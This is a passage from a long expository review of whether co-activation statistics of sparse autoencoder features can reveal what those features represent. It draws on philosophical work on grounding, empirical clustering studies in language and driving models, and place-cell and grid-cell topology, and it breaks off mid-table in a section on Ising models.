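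They expect text to contain evidence of conceptual roles because people's conceptual roles produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite a mathematical result that a series of measurements of one variable can be enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several variables. The analogy shows that a limited record can contain a surprising amount of information, but it only partly applies to co-activation. The reconstruction depends on the order of the measurements, which pairwise counts discard, and it recovers the system's geometry without identifying the system.

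Piantadosi and Hill conclude that anyone looking for meaning in a model should study how its internal states relate to one another. Co-activation is a poor substitute for those relationships, since features for stamps, letters and payment would fire together whether a person paid for the stamp or used stamps as payment. Piantadosi and Hill also write that having the right relationships lets a person determine what a word refers to, but for a word like "stamp" this is plausible only if the person already knows what letters and payment are.

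### How an internal state could refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the critics that relations among representations cannot establish reference, but argue that some language models have more than these relations. Their "vector grounding problem" is Harnad's problem restated for systems that compute with vectors. They distinguish five connections that researchers call grounding. The table below applies each one to a representation of "dog".

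| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to | Present in an anonymous record? |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs | No |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images or sounds of dogs | Only as firing with other numbered features |
| Relational | Related concepts, such as "pet" and "furry" | Partly, as joint firing |
| Communicative | What two speakers in a conversation both take "dog" to mean | No |
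| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs | No |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to things in the world, such as dogs. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which doesn't explain how any of them came to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that many different networks of representations could be internally coherent, so something else has to determine which one fits our world. They cite Newman's objection to make a related point, that a mapping between two structures is too easy to find. They allow that words like "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

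To explain reference, they turn to philosophical theories of how mental states come to be about things. Most of these theories combine a causal link with a requirement about use. Neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, carry information about edges because edges in view cause them to fire. But smoke also carries information about fire this way, without representing it, so many philosophers add that the system must use the information.

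The account also depends on history. Evolution selected V1 neurons for detecting edges, so detecting edges is their function, and it is an error when one fires with no edge present. If the neuron had no function, that firing would just be a response to something else. Learning can also establish functions, so the account could extend to artificial networks.

Feature 3450 seems to satisfy these conditions for representing Arabic script. Arabic text causes it to fire. Setting it to zero made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse, so the model uses the information. Training adjusted the model to predict better, which gives the information a function. Strictly, this content belongs to the pattern in the model's activations that the feature picks out, because the model never uses the dictionary.

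Having a function also makes error possible. If the underlying pattern's function is to track Arabic script, feature 3450's many faint activations on other text may be errors, either by the model or by the autoencoder.

### Two different gaps

An analyst who discards the inputs is in the octopus's position. They can learn which signals occur together, but not what any of them is about. The octopus's ignorance doesn't change what the islanders' messages mean. "Coconut" still refers to coconuts when one islander sends it to the other. Similarly, feature 3450 responds to Arabic script whether or not anyone keeps the text, and cells in V1 detect edges even though a neuroscientist who had recordings from them but no record of what the animal saw might never discover this.

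A feature can therefore have content even when an interpreter cannot find it in the co-activation record. Whether it has content depends on what causes it to fire, how the model uses the underlying pattern and how that pattern developed. An interpreter who has only the co-activation record lacks this evidence, like someone reading a copy of Harnad's dictionary from which the pictures beside the entries have been removed.

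The analyst is worse off than the octopus in some ways, because pairwise counts omit the order of the signals and the analyst cannot send a message and observe the reply. But the analyst could learn what a feature represents much more easily. Seeing the text on which feature 3450 fires would be enough for them to recognise Arabic at once, whereas the octopus would still not connect a coconut with the signal after seeing one.

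A tidy set of neighbours in the co-activation record also does not show that a feature represents something. A feature can have such neighbours even if the model never uses the information in its direction. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's criteria, that feature would carry information without representing anything, as smoke does. Its co-activation statistics could be the same as those of a feature that the model relies on.

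### When the inputs are only text

One objection to the comparison with V1 is that edges are in the world, whereas a text-only model's inputs are words, and Bender and Koller regard words without a speaker's intent as mere form. If the inputs are ungrounded, the features they activate might seem ungrounded too.

The grounding objection does not apply to features that represent properties of text. Arabic script, academic citations and positions in a sentence are all in the model's input, so these features don't need a connection to anything outside it. The objection does apply to a feature for flowers, because even if it fires on "petal" and "bouquet", no flower has ever directly caused it to fire.

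Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that much human reference is equally indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they heard of it from others. Language models learn from text by people who had contact with the world, or who learned from someone who had. Mandelkern and Linzen argue similarly in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument as follows: we can refer to the mathematician Peano because we belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and models trained on that community's writing may inherit that ability.

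A sceptic can reply that people who hear about uranium already have direct experience of metal, weight and danger, while a text-only model has none. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models lack this experience but deny that reference requires it. Whether it does is probably the central disagreement, and the uranium example doesn't settle it.

Their account also requires the right history, because indirect causes alone are not enough. Next-token prediction is judged only against text, so they locate reference to the world mainly in models later trained on human feedback. People rank these models' answers partly for truthfulness, and training rewards the kinds of answers they prefer. The facts therefore help determine whether an output is correct. They suggest, more tentatively, that examples in a prompt can set a similar standard.

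Access to images would not be enough to give a model reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, lacks reference because nothing in its training sets a standard of truth about the world. They also imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do. A model trained to predict those recordings would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still learn from records.

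This account oddly implies that a model's flower feature could refer to flowers after training on human feedback but not before, even if its co-activation record stayed the same. Reference would then depend on a difference that is absent from the record. Piantadosi and Hill would resist the idea of such a sharp change. They note that the word "water" was meaningful before anyone knew water's chemical composition, and that the discovery only enriched the concept.

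Labelling a feature does not require settling this dispute. Someone who read the inputs could call the feature "text about flowers", which both sides can accept. They disagree about whether "flowers" would also be correct. The anonymous record isn't enough for the analyst to work out either label.

### How much of the world text conveys

Some of the disagreement is empirical, because researchers can measure how much a model learns from text about things it has never perceived. In an early test from 2021, Abdou and colleagues reported that the arrangement of colour words in language models partly matched a colour space based on human perception. Recent work covers many more kinds of knowledge.

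Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and models rate about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. Each model received the same instructions as the people and rated the words four times.

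The ratings covered 18 scales. Seven, such as how emotionally arousing "flower" is, did not concern a specific sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. Xu and colleagues compared how closely each model agreed with individual people with how closely people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

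| | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All comparisons | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Finding no evidence of a gap doesn't show that model and human ratings match, but the decline across the columns is steep. "Pasta" and "roses" might both score highly for smell even though pasta is much more like noodles, so a second analysis combined the scales. It compared the distances between words in each model with those in each person's ratings. For the two OpenAI models, the match was 0.13 standard deviations worse for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor scales, but 1.87 worse for movement. For the Google models, it was more than two standard deviations worse for both.

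The models trained on images were closer to people on vision-related scales. This fits the idea that text conveys visual experience poorly, although GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in ways other than its access to images.

A follow-up suggests that low scores partly reflect how models use what they have learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human sensorimotor ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English to 0.577, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

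The improvement on words outside the training set suggests that the model already had much of the relevant information and needed the ratings to learn how to apply it. The improvement varied across words, since the words on which the original model did best were not generally those on which the retrained model did best. People supplied the ratings as numbers, so the experiment gave the model no experience of smelling or touching anything.

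Both experiments measured answers to prompts, and a model's features could contain more than its answers show. Still, a flower feature in a text-only model probably matches the emotional side of the human concept better than its smell or texture. An analyst who tries to identify features by comparing their neighbours with what people know about the world would probably find fewer clues for concepts that people know mainly through their bodies.

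## Do features that fire together share a subject?

Comparing a feature's neighbours with what people know about the world only helps if features that fire together share a subject. This is the weakest of the three claims for co-activation, and several teams have tested it on real dictionaries since 2024. The groups they found usually make sense to a reader, but in each case the researchers learned what a group was about from something other than the co-activation record.

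### Code, conversation and science

Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through Google's small language model Gemma-2-2b. They recorded which features fired in a layer-12 dictionary of about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active per token. They used at most four 256-token blocks from each document, or at most 200,000 blocks in total. They then computed phi for every pair of features and applied spectral clustering to the resulting table. This method treats the table as a network in which associated features have strong links, and uses the table's eigenvectors to divide the network into a chosen number of groups while breaking as few strong links as possible.

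With two groups, the method separated features that fire mainly on code and mathematics from those that fire mainly on English prose. With three, it mostly split the English group into features for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and features for long scientific papers. Li and colleagues tried four other measures of association, including Jaccard similarity, and found the code and mathematics group with each. This agreement is reassuring because such measures can rank the same pairs of features very differently.

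The clustering produced only sets of numbered features. To find out what each set specialised in, the researchers ran 10,000 documents through the model and noted which set had the largest share of its features firing in each block. They then tallied the results by document type, which the Pile records for every document. The name "code and mathematics" therefore came from the Pile's document types.

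Part of this result is unsurprising because the window is long. A 256-token block of Python is nearly all Python, so features for brackets, indentation and variable names will co-occur even if they have nothing else in common. A feature for terse English instructions could join them if such instructions appear mostly in code comments. A feature's group shows where it tends to fire, which is a good guide to its subject but can differ from it.

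Li and colleagues ran a stronger test using the features' decoder directions, which they had not used to form the co-occurrence groups. They grouped the features again by the similarity of their directions, and the two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction. On features it had not seen, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

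These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't show how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 features even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. Li and colleagues leave open why the relationship exists. One possible and fairly mundane reason is that features with similar decoder directions probably also have similar encoder templates, and so respond to the same activation vectors.

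Shorter windows can pick out narrower subjects. The sentence-level graph in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* lines up with the chapters of a textbook and, within one chapter, with four subchapters on respiratory topics. The method had no access to the chapter or subchapter headings when it built the graph. Readers learn from those headings that a region of the graph concerns respiration.

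### Left turns and right turns

Co-activation also produces sensible groups in a network that isn't a language model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a model that plans a car's path. The model receives a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). They linked two features if their phi coefficient was above 0.35 and kept every connected set of at least three features. This gave four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. A second clustering method, which needs no threshold, put 94.3% of the features in the same groups.

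Gagvani and colleagues assigned each driving scene to the group with the highest average activation, then named each group after the most common instruction among its scenes. They named two groups "straight", one "left" and one "right". These names matched the actual instruction in 98.3% of scenes overall, and in 99.8% of scenes with straight driving, 92.9% with left turns and 86.4% with right turns. Those figures imply that straight driving makes up roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes, so always guessing "straight" would be right that often. The accuracy on turns is better evidence, because that guess would get every turn wrong.

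However, the groups reflected the route instruction, which the model receives as an input. That instruction alone accounted for 26.1% of the variation in the features, compared with 14.3% for the camera image alone. Speed separated the two straight groups, one associated with stopped or slow scenes and the other with fast ones, but the car's recent speed is also an input.

Naming the groups also required the instructions. Without them, an analyst might guess that two of the four clusters were counterparts but, as with the months of the year, would need outside knowledge to tell which one corresponded to turning left.

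### Finer groups and families

Three or four groups are too few to tell us much about most features. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) needed a much finer division to predict what a language model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They grouped features that tend to be active together, for example on the same prompts, because large dictionaries often split one behaviour among several narrow features. In one version of the method, they instead grouped features for the answers by whether the gap in activity between the preferred and the rejected answer varied similarly across examples.

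Bhalla and colleagues used the dataset alone to predict how much the activity of feature groups would rise or fall after training, and their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. This is good evidence that the groups track something in the data, but weaker evidence that each has a single subject, since the activity of a group that mixes subjects could be just as predictable.

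Another language model, GPT-5-mini, described the groups after reading sample texts. One group covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship. This is a reasonable subject, but a feature in the group might represent Judaism, Christianity, something they share, or the style in which people write about them.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure within such groups. They used text embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. Each embedding represents a whole abstract with one vector, so two features fire together if both are active for the same abstract.

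They divided each co-occurrence count by the frequency of one of the two features and discarded weak links. They then built a maximum spanning tree from the remaining links, keeping the strongest ones that connect the features without forming a loop. Finally, they pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. This produced "feature families", each with a broad parent and narrower children. For example, a feature for galaxies might be the parent of features for spiral galaxies and galaxy mergers.

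The table gives median results for the six dictionaries analysed most closely, except in the last column, which gives a share of all features. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well GPT-4o predicted from a family's description which abstracts would activate that family.

| Abstracts and dictionary size | Parent–child co-firing ÷ child–child | F1 of description | Features in well-described families |
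|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, 3,072 | 10.99 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Astrophysics, 6,144 | 11.75 | 0.86 | 31% |
| Astrophysics, 9,216 | 6.87 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Machine learning, 3,072 | 2.44 | 0.73 | 23% |
| Machine learning, 6,144 | 3.50 | 0.73 | 30% |
| Machine learning, 9,216 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 41% |

The F1 scores suggest that the typical family has a common subject. The evidence for a hierarchy is less convincing. A method that forbids loops and always points from frequent to rare features will find parents and children in almost any co-activation data. The ratio in the table is meant to test whether the hierarchy is real, because the children of a real parent should fire with it more than with one another. But the ratio appears to use counts that aren't adjusted for how often each feature fires. If a parent fired ten times as often as each of its children, the ratio would be about 10 even if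 all the features fired independently.

The families also depended on labels. O'Neill and colleagues included only features that already had accurate labels, which GPT-4o had written after reading abstracts. GPT-4o then wrote each family's description from its members' labels, so co-activation determined only which labels GPT-4o combined.

### Firing on the same token

Counting joint firing across a block of text or an abstract can group features that never respond to the same word. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom instead counted joint firing on single tokens and compared the counts with those expected if features were independent. They used dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features for the language model GPT-2 small, and others for Gemma-2-2b. The real counts were more spread out than expected. Many pairs fired together less often than they would by chance, and some more often.

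Joint firing became rarer as the dictionaries grew, partly because the number of active features per token in GPT-2 small levelled off at around 30. Doubling the size of an already large dictionary therefore makes the average pair about a quarter as likely to fire together. But pairs that fired together more often than chance also became less common, and the groups shrank. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary might represent a red circle with separate features for "red" and "circle", while a larger one has room for a single "red circle" feature. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) still reports more joint firing than expected by chance in large dictionaries. An analyst with a larger dictionary may therefore have more specific features to identify but fewer strong associations for grouping them.

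Clarke and colleagues linked features by Jaccard similarity, then removed weak links until no group had more than 200 members. They named each group by reading texts that activated its features and checking which output tokens those features promoted. The cases they studied often fell into two categories, composition and ambiguity.

In composition, features combine to represent something that none of them represents alone. One group of features in Gemma-2-2b fires on "of" in phrases such as "one of" and "all of". A central feature fires every time, and others modify it. The phrase tends to be something like "many of" when the feature for "some of" is more active than the one for "all of", and "almost all of" when the feature for "all of" is stronger. The same features fire in both cases, so a record of only whether each feature fired would not distinguish them.

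Ambiguity groups form because a word can have more than one reading. One group in GPT-2 small has features for different uses of "how", including questions ("How did you guys meet?") and degree ("how difficult this issue is"). When the context is unclear, as in "how I train you", several of these features fire at once. Both kinds of group have a recognisable subject, but the features for "some of" and "all of" fire together because they contribute to one meaning, while the features for "how" fire together because they represent competing interpretations. Someone who knew only that the features were in the same group could not tell which explanation applied.

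Another group in GPT-2 small contains one feature for each day of the week and an eighth, number 8838. The seven day features rarely fire together, but feature 8838 links them by firing with each one when the token has no space before the word. This pattern suggested that feature 8838 represents day names without a preceding space. Examined alone, it looks like a second "Tuesday" feature because it responds most strongly to Tuesdays.

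This is one of the best arguments for studying co-activation, because examining the features that fire together corrected a mistake that top-activating texts encouraged. But Clarke and colleagues still had to read the tokens to learn that the feature marked a missing space. They disagree slightly with Clarke's earlier talk about how often interpreting a feature requires looking at its group. The talk's abstract states that only a subset of these jointly firing features can be interpreted one at a time, while the fuller study finds that they are still largely interpretable on their own.

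Groups can also leave out features that clearly belong. The months group in GPT-2 small has no feature for May, although the dictionary contains one. In Gemma-2-2b, a group for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". To check whether their clustering method was at fault, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly, to find a direction for number words. The feature for "one" matched that direction more closely than any other feature, yet it rarely fired with the features for other numbers. The connection was therefore missing from the co-activation counts themselves, which the clustering method had reflected correctly. Clarke and colleagues suspect absorption. Whatever the cause, a feature's absence from a group is poor evidence that it has a different subject.

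We can't tell from these examples how often groups are meaningful, because Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable ones. In Gemma-2-2b they searched mainly among groups of five to seven features, and they found that model's groups generally harder to interpret.

### Testing groups by changing the output

A group of features can look coherent to a reader without affecting the model's answers. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested for this effect by switching groups on and off. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that combined a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city". At every layer, they kept the five most active features on each token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9, then removed features that fire on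 more than 1% of tokens in general text. They call each remaining connected set a component.

Deng and colleagues tested a component by setting the features for the concept or relation in the prompt to zero and amplifying those for a different one. For example, they asked about China's language while suppressing the China component and amplifying the Nigeria component. The model's most likely answer became "English", Nigeria's official language, with a probability of 71%. The table shows how often such interventions produced the intended answer.

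| What the intervention replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, such as China with Nigeria | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation, such as capital with language | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Steering worked 23% of the time on average for verb relations, but the rate varied widely between them. It worked 81% of the time for the first letter of a verb and 31% for its capitalised form, but never for a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that synonyms and antonyms depend too much on context for one component to promote the right word.

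On country facts, the researchers also tried using only the feature with the largest effect on the output. This worked 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, which was worse than using the full components. The components' effects were also mostly specific. When the researchers switched off components for some country facts, the model still answered questions about other country facts almost perfectly, and its accuracy on translation fell only to 93%. But switching off verb components reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

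This is stronger evidence than a plausible list of texts, because it shows that features with correlated activations can influence the same part of an answer. But the short prompts make high correlations easier to get. In a prompt of a few dozen tokens, two features that fire equally strongly on "China" and nowhere else have a correlation of 1, whether they represent China, Asia or place names. And since each layer of a language model passes much of its information on to the next, some links may connect versions of the same feature in successive layers rather than different features with a common subject.

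Deng and colleagues knew the subject of every prompt before they looked for components. They had hoped to use the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. GPT-4o mini had written these descriptions from texts that activate each feature. Many were helpful, but none of the descriptions for components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. Some components for "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some for translation languages had descriptions about programming.

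The researchers therefore chose components partly by watching how the output changed. They used co-activation to find candidates, then named them using the prompts and interventions. For example, when they switched off a country component in a prompt about China's capital, the model's top answers became Madrid and Warsaw, which suggested that the component had supplied the country. No single component had such a clear effect for translation or verbs, so they combined several by hand.

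The unreliable descriptions also make it harder to judge groups by their members' labels. If a group of features seems to mix Scotland with beauty, either the grouping or the labels may be wrong.

### From a group to its members

These experiments are good evidence that features that fire together tend to share a subject. The kind of subject depends on the window. Co-activation within blocks of 256 tokens separates types of document, within abstracts it separates topics in a science, and on single tokens it separates uses of a word. The evidence is weaker for rare or isolated features such as the feature for "one", and nobody has shown that most features in a large dictionary belong to a coherent group.

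A group's subject is still only a rough guide to what any one of its features represents. For example, the Tuesday-like feature in the weekday group marks a missing space. Even a component that reliably affects the output can be interpreted in more than one way. When Deng and colleagues tried to steer the model from "break" and "hide" to the past tense of "sink", it produced "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the component for "sink" may represent words beginning with "s".

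Knowing a group's subject also leaves many ways to label its features. If an analyst divided a dictionary of 16,384 features evenly into 800 groups, each would contain about 20. Even if the analyst knew that one group concerned religion and had a complete list of its 20 concepts, there would be $20!$, or about 2.4 quintillion, ways to match those concepts to the features. To narrow them down, the analyst would need to know how the features within the group relate to one another.

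## Can co-firing show the shape of a concept spread over many features?

The features in a group may be related because each covers part of one continuous concept, such as temperature or the time of year. The best evidence that co-firing can reveal this kind of order comes from neuroscience, where researchers can check the answer. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in one region of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Together, the place fields cover all of the surroundings.

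In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, Curto and Itskov (2008) asked how much of the room someone could reconstruct from the firing of these cells without knowing where any cell's field is. An analyst who has a co-activation record of unlabeled features is in much the same position.

### From overlapping fields to a map

If two place cells fire at nearly the same moment, their fields probably overlap, because the rat has to be in both. Curto and Itskov therefore recorded which groups of cells fired within the same 250-millisecond window.

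We can turn these groups into a map by drawing a dot for each cell and a line between any two cells that fire together. We then fill in the triangle between any three cells that all fire together, and do the same in higher dimensions for larger groups. Mathematicians call the result the nerve of the fields.

Suppose each pair of three cells sometimes fires together, but all three never do. The triangle stays hollow, which indicates that the fields surround a hole, such as a pillar that the rat has to walk around. If all three cells sometimes fire together, the triangle is filled in and there is no hole. As with the three-feature patterns earlier, the pairwise counts can be identical in both cases, so the method needs the full record of which cells fire at each moment.

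This works if every field is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the field stays inside it. The nerve then has the same number of separate pieces and the same holes as the area that the fields cover. This result is the nerve theorem, which *The neural ring* (Curto, Itskov and colleagues, 2012) applies to neurons.

Without convexity, we can infer almost nothing about the space from the record. Curto and colleagues prove that any set of firing patterns then fits some space of any dimension we choose. We can construct one by giving each pattern its own small, separate region and making each cell's field out of all the regions whose patterns include that cell. A record from a single room would fit these separate regions perfectly. The result resembles Newman's objection to Russell, since we can't learn what produced a record from a structure that would fit any record.

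The assumption that fields are convex doesn't come from the record, but the record can sometimes show that it is false. Suppose three cells produce every possible pattern except two: all three never fire together, and cell 3 never fires alone. Cell 3's field overlaps cell 1's in one place and cell 2's in another. If the fields were convex, a rat walking straight between those places would stay inside cell 3's field. It would have to cross a spot where all three fields overlap or a spot covered only by cell 3's. Neither pattern occurs, so the fields can't all be convex.

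*Topology of cognitive maps* (2022) notes that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each field and each overlap could shrink to a point without tearing. But some real place fields have holes or come in separate pieces, and the theorem then fails. *What can topology tell us about the neural code?* (2016) gives an example in which fields that violate this condition cover a ring, but their nerve has no hole.

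Curto and Itskov found a way around one of these problems: some place cells, 5% to 10% in a typical enclosure about a metre wide, have two separate fields. If enough other cells cover each area, the groups that include such a cell fall into two unconnected sets, and the method can treat it as two cells. An analyst might be able to do the same with a feature that responds to two unrelated things.

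### How accurate the map is

Curto and Itskov tested the method on simulated rats in five square environments with between zero and four holes. In each of 300 trials, they simulated 70 place cells with randomly placed fields. With little noise, the method recovered the correct topology nearly every time. It still did so in more than half of the trials when 10% of each cell's spikes occurred at random times. When they mixed cells from different environments, every trial produced higher-dimensional holes that no flat room could have. The method can therefore also show that a record does not come from a single flat space.

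They also reconstructed distances by treating each group of co-firing cells as a location, linking groups that differed by one cell, and making the links shorter when the groups shared more cells. With 90 cells, distances on the map were off by an average of 3.6% of the room's width, less than a third of a typical field's radius.

This accuracy depends on the fields being stable, similar in size and smaller than any hole, and on their covering the whole area together. Curto and Itskov also used simulated fields to estimate in advance how distance depends on the number of shared cells. Nobody has an equivalent rule for learned features, or any guarantee that they cover similar amounts of a concept.

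Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, found evidence of geometry in real recordings using only pairwise correlations. They recorded 88 place cells in a rat exploring an open area, then linked pairs of cells one at a time, starting with the most strongly correlated. They filled in every set of cells that were all linked to one another and counted the remaining holes.

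If correlation reflects distance, holes should fill quickly. When cell A's field is near cell B's, and B's is near C's, A's can't be far from C's, so the line that completes the triangle tends to appear soon. The recording had about a tenth as many holes as shuffled versions of the same correlations, which matched what Giusti and colleagues expected from points in space. Eight of their nine recordings passed this test.

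Because the method uses only the ranking, it doesn't matter how correlation falls with distance. For features, PMI and $M^\star$ would give the same result, since both rise with the ratio of observed to expected joint firing. Phi and Jaccard similarity could give different results.

Giusti and colleagues then simulated cells that responded to position without coherent fields, by cutting each field into small squares and shuffling them. Two of the three kinds of hole they counted no longer matched a geometric arrangement, so the test detects more than a shared dependence on position. But real cells passed the test in all five recordings of rats running on a wheel and in three of four recordings during REM sleep, when the animals were not moving through a room. Giusti and colleagues conclude that the hippocampal network itself shapes the geometry. An orderly pattern of co-firing is therefore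 weak evidence of what the cells are responding to at the time.

### A doughnut that is not the room

The shape in a record matches the shape of the thing represented for place cells, but not for grid cells, which are in the nearby entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many locations, which form a repeating hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells whose patterns have the same spacing and orientation form a module.

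When a rat walks the length of one repeat, the module's activity returns to where it started. This happens in two independent directions, so the activity should lie on a torus, a surface that loops back on itself in two directions, like the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this prediction on six modules from three rats. They treated the firing rates of a module's cells at each moment as one point, grew a ball around every point, and looked for holes that lasted as the balls expanded. All six modules had the signature of a torus, which is a single piece with two loops and one enclosed cavity.

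The rats were in a square enclosure, so an analyst who assumed that the recorded activity has the same shape as the environment would wrongly conclude that the enclosure was a torus. The activity also formed a torus when the rats were on a track shaped like a wagon wheel. During sleep, it did so in five of the six modules in REM and in four in deeper sleep.

Gardner and colleagues had sorted cells into modules using maps of where each cell fired, which is information from outside the record. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) instead grouped cells by correlations in their firing over time, using recordings of mice running through a virtual corridor. They found a torus in many of the groups. Separating the cells mattered in data from one of Gardner's rats, where 483 grid cells analysed together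 showed no recognisable shape but a group of 75 showed three clear circles.

Hermansen and colleagues compared those circles with the rat's recorded head direction and position, and found that one followed head direction and the other two followed the repeats of the grid. The shape may also have more than one source, since *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) reports that neural oscillations are important for the torus to appear.

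A map built from co-firing therefore doesn't show which room it represents or which wall faces north. Curto and Itskov's reconstruction also has no scale, and they had to rotate and align it using known positions before comparing it with the room. A map of a square room fits the walls in eight ways, because it can be rotated by quarter turns and flipped over.

The map does not even show that the variable is space. Cells that track head direction form a ring, as do visual cortex cells that respond to the angle of an edge, and the months formed a circle in word statistics. Curto and Itskov acknowledge that identifying a stimulus also depends on the active neuron's type and location in the brain, which would give the analyst an anchor.

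### Surfaces inside a language model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found similar shapes in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. They gave it prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as the temperature outside, and examined the activations in layer 19. Temperatures and ages formed lines, days of the week a circle, and years a helix. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness.

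These shapes are manifolds, which here means low-dimensional curves or surfaces in a space with thousands of dimensions. The model also uses them. When the researchers moved its activations along the circle from Wednesday towards Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly.

A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild such a surface from fixed directions. It can do this compactly with a small set of features that all fire on every point and represent position by how strongly each one fires. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this "capture". For example, a circle lies in a plane, which two directions can span.

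The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different parts of the surface, as place cells cover different parts of a room. In its cleanest form, called shattering, the parts hardly overlap and few features fire at any one point. In dilution, several features fire at each point, and the set changes gradually along the surface. The autoencoder then uses many more features than it needs, and no small group of them accounts for the whole surface.

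These differences affect how much of the shape can be recovered from a record of only ones and zeros. Under perfect capture, every feature in the group fires on every point, so the record contains no information about position. Under perfect shattering, the features never fire together, and their nerve is a set of unconnected dots. The analyst could recover their order only from other features that fire with them, as the seasonal words revealed the order of the months. Dilution most resembles place cells, because neighbouring features overlap. It may preserve the most information about order in a binary record, although Bhalla, Fel and colleagues consider it the worst case for interpretability.

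### Separating direct from indirect dependence

Before looking for an order among features, the analyst has to find which ones belong to the same surface. Raw co-activation doesn't reliably identify them, because two features can fire together often just because both are common or their concepts tend to appear in the same texts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They cite a 2006 study in which Schneidman and colleagues used the model to show that interactions between pairs account for most of the correlation in groups of real neurons.

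Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if feature $i$ fires and $-1$ if it doesn't. The model assigns each complete pattern of firing the probability

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ sets feature $i$'s general tendency to fire. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. The meaning of a coupling is clearer from the probability that one feature fires when the states of all the others are known:

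$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{all others}) = \sigma\Big(2h_i + 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function word2vec used to turn inner products into probabilities. If feature $j$ switches on while everything else stays the same, the log-odds that feature $i$ fires rise by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of zero means feature $j$ provides no further information about feature $i$ once the other features are known.

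If a record contained only two features, the coupling would be a quarter of the logarithm of $m_{11}m_{00}/(m_{10}m_{01})$, where the $m$ terms are the four counts introduced earlier. For features A and B in that example, this is $\tfrac14\ln 65 \approx 1.04$. For the dense but unrelated features E and F, it is zero, because the fields fully account for how often they fire together.

A third feature shows the model's main advantage over PMI. Suppose half of all passages are recipes and one feature fires on exactly those passages. Two other features, one for onions and one for ovens, each fire on 80% of recipes and 20% of other passages. Within each type of passage, these two fire independently of each other.

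| | Onions and ovens | Onions and recipes |
|---|---|---|
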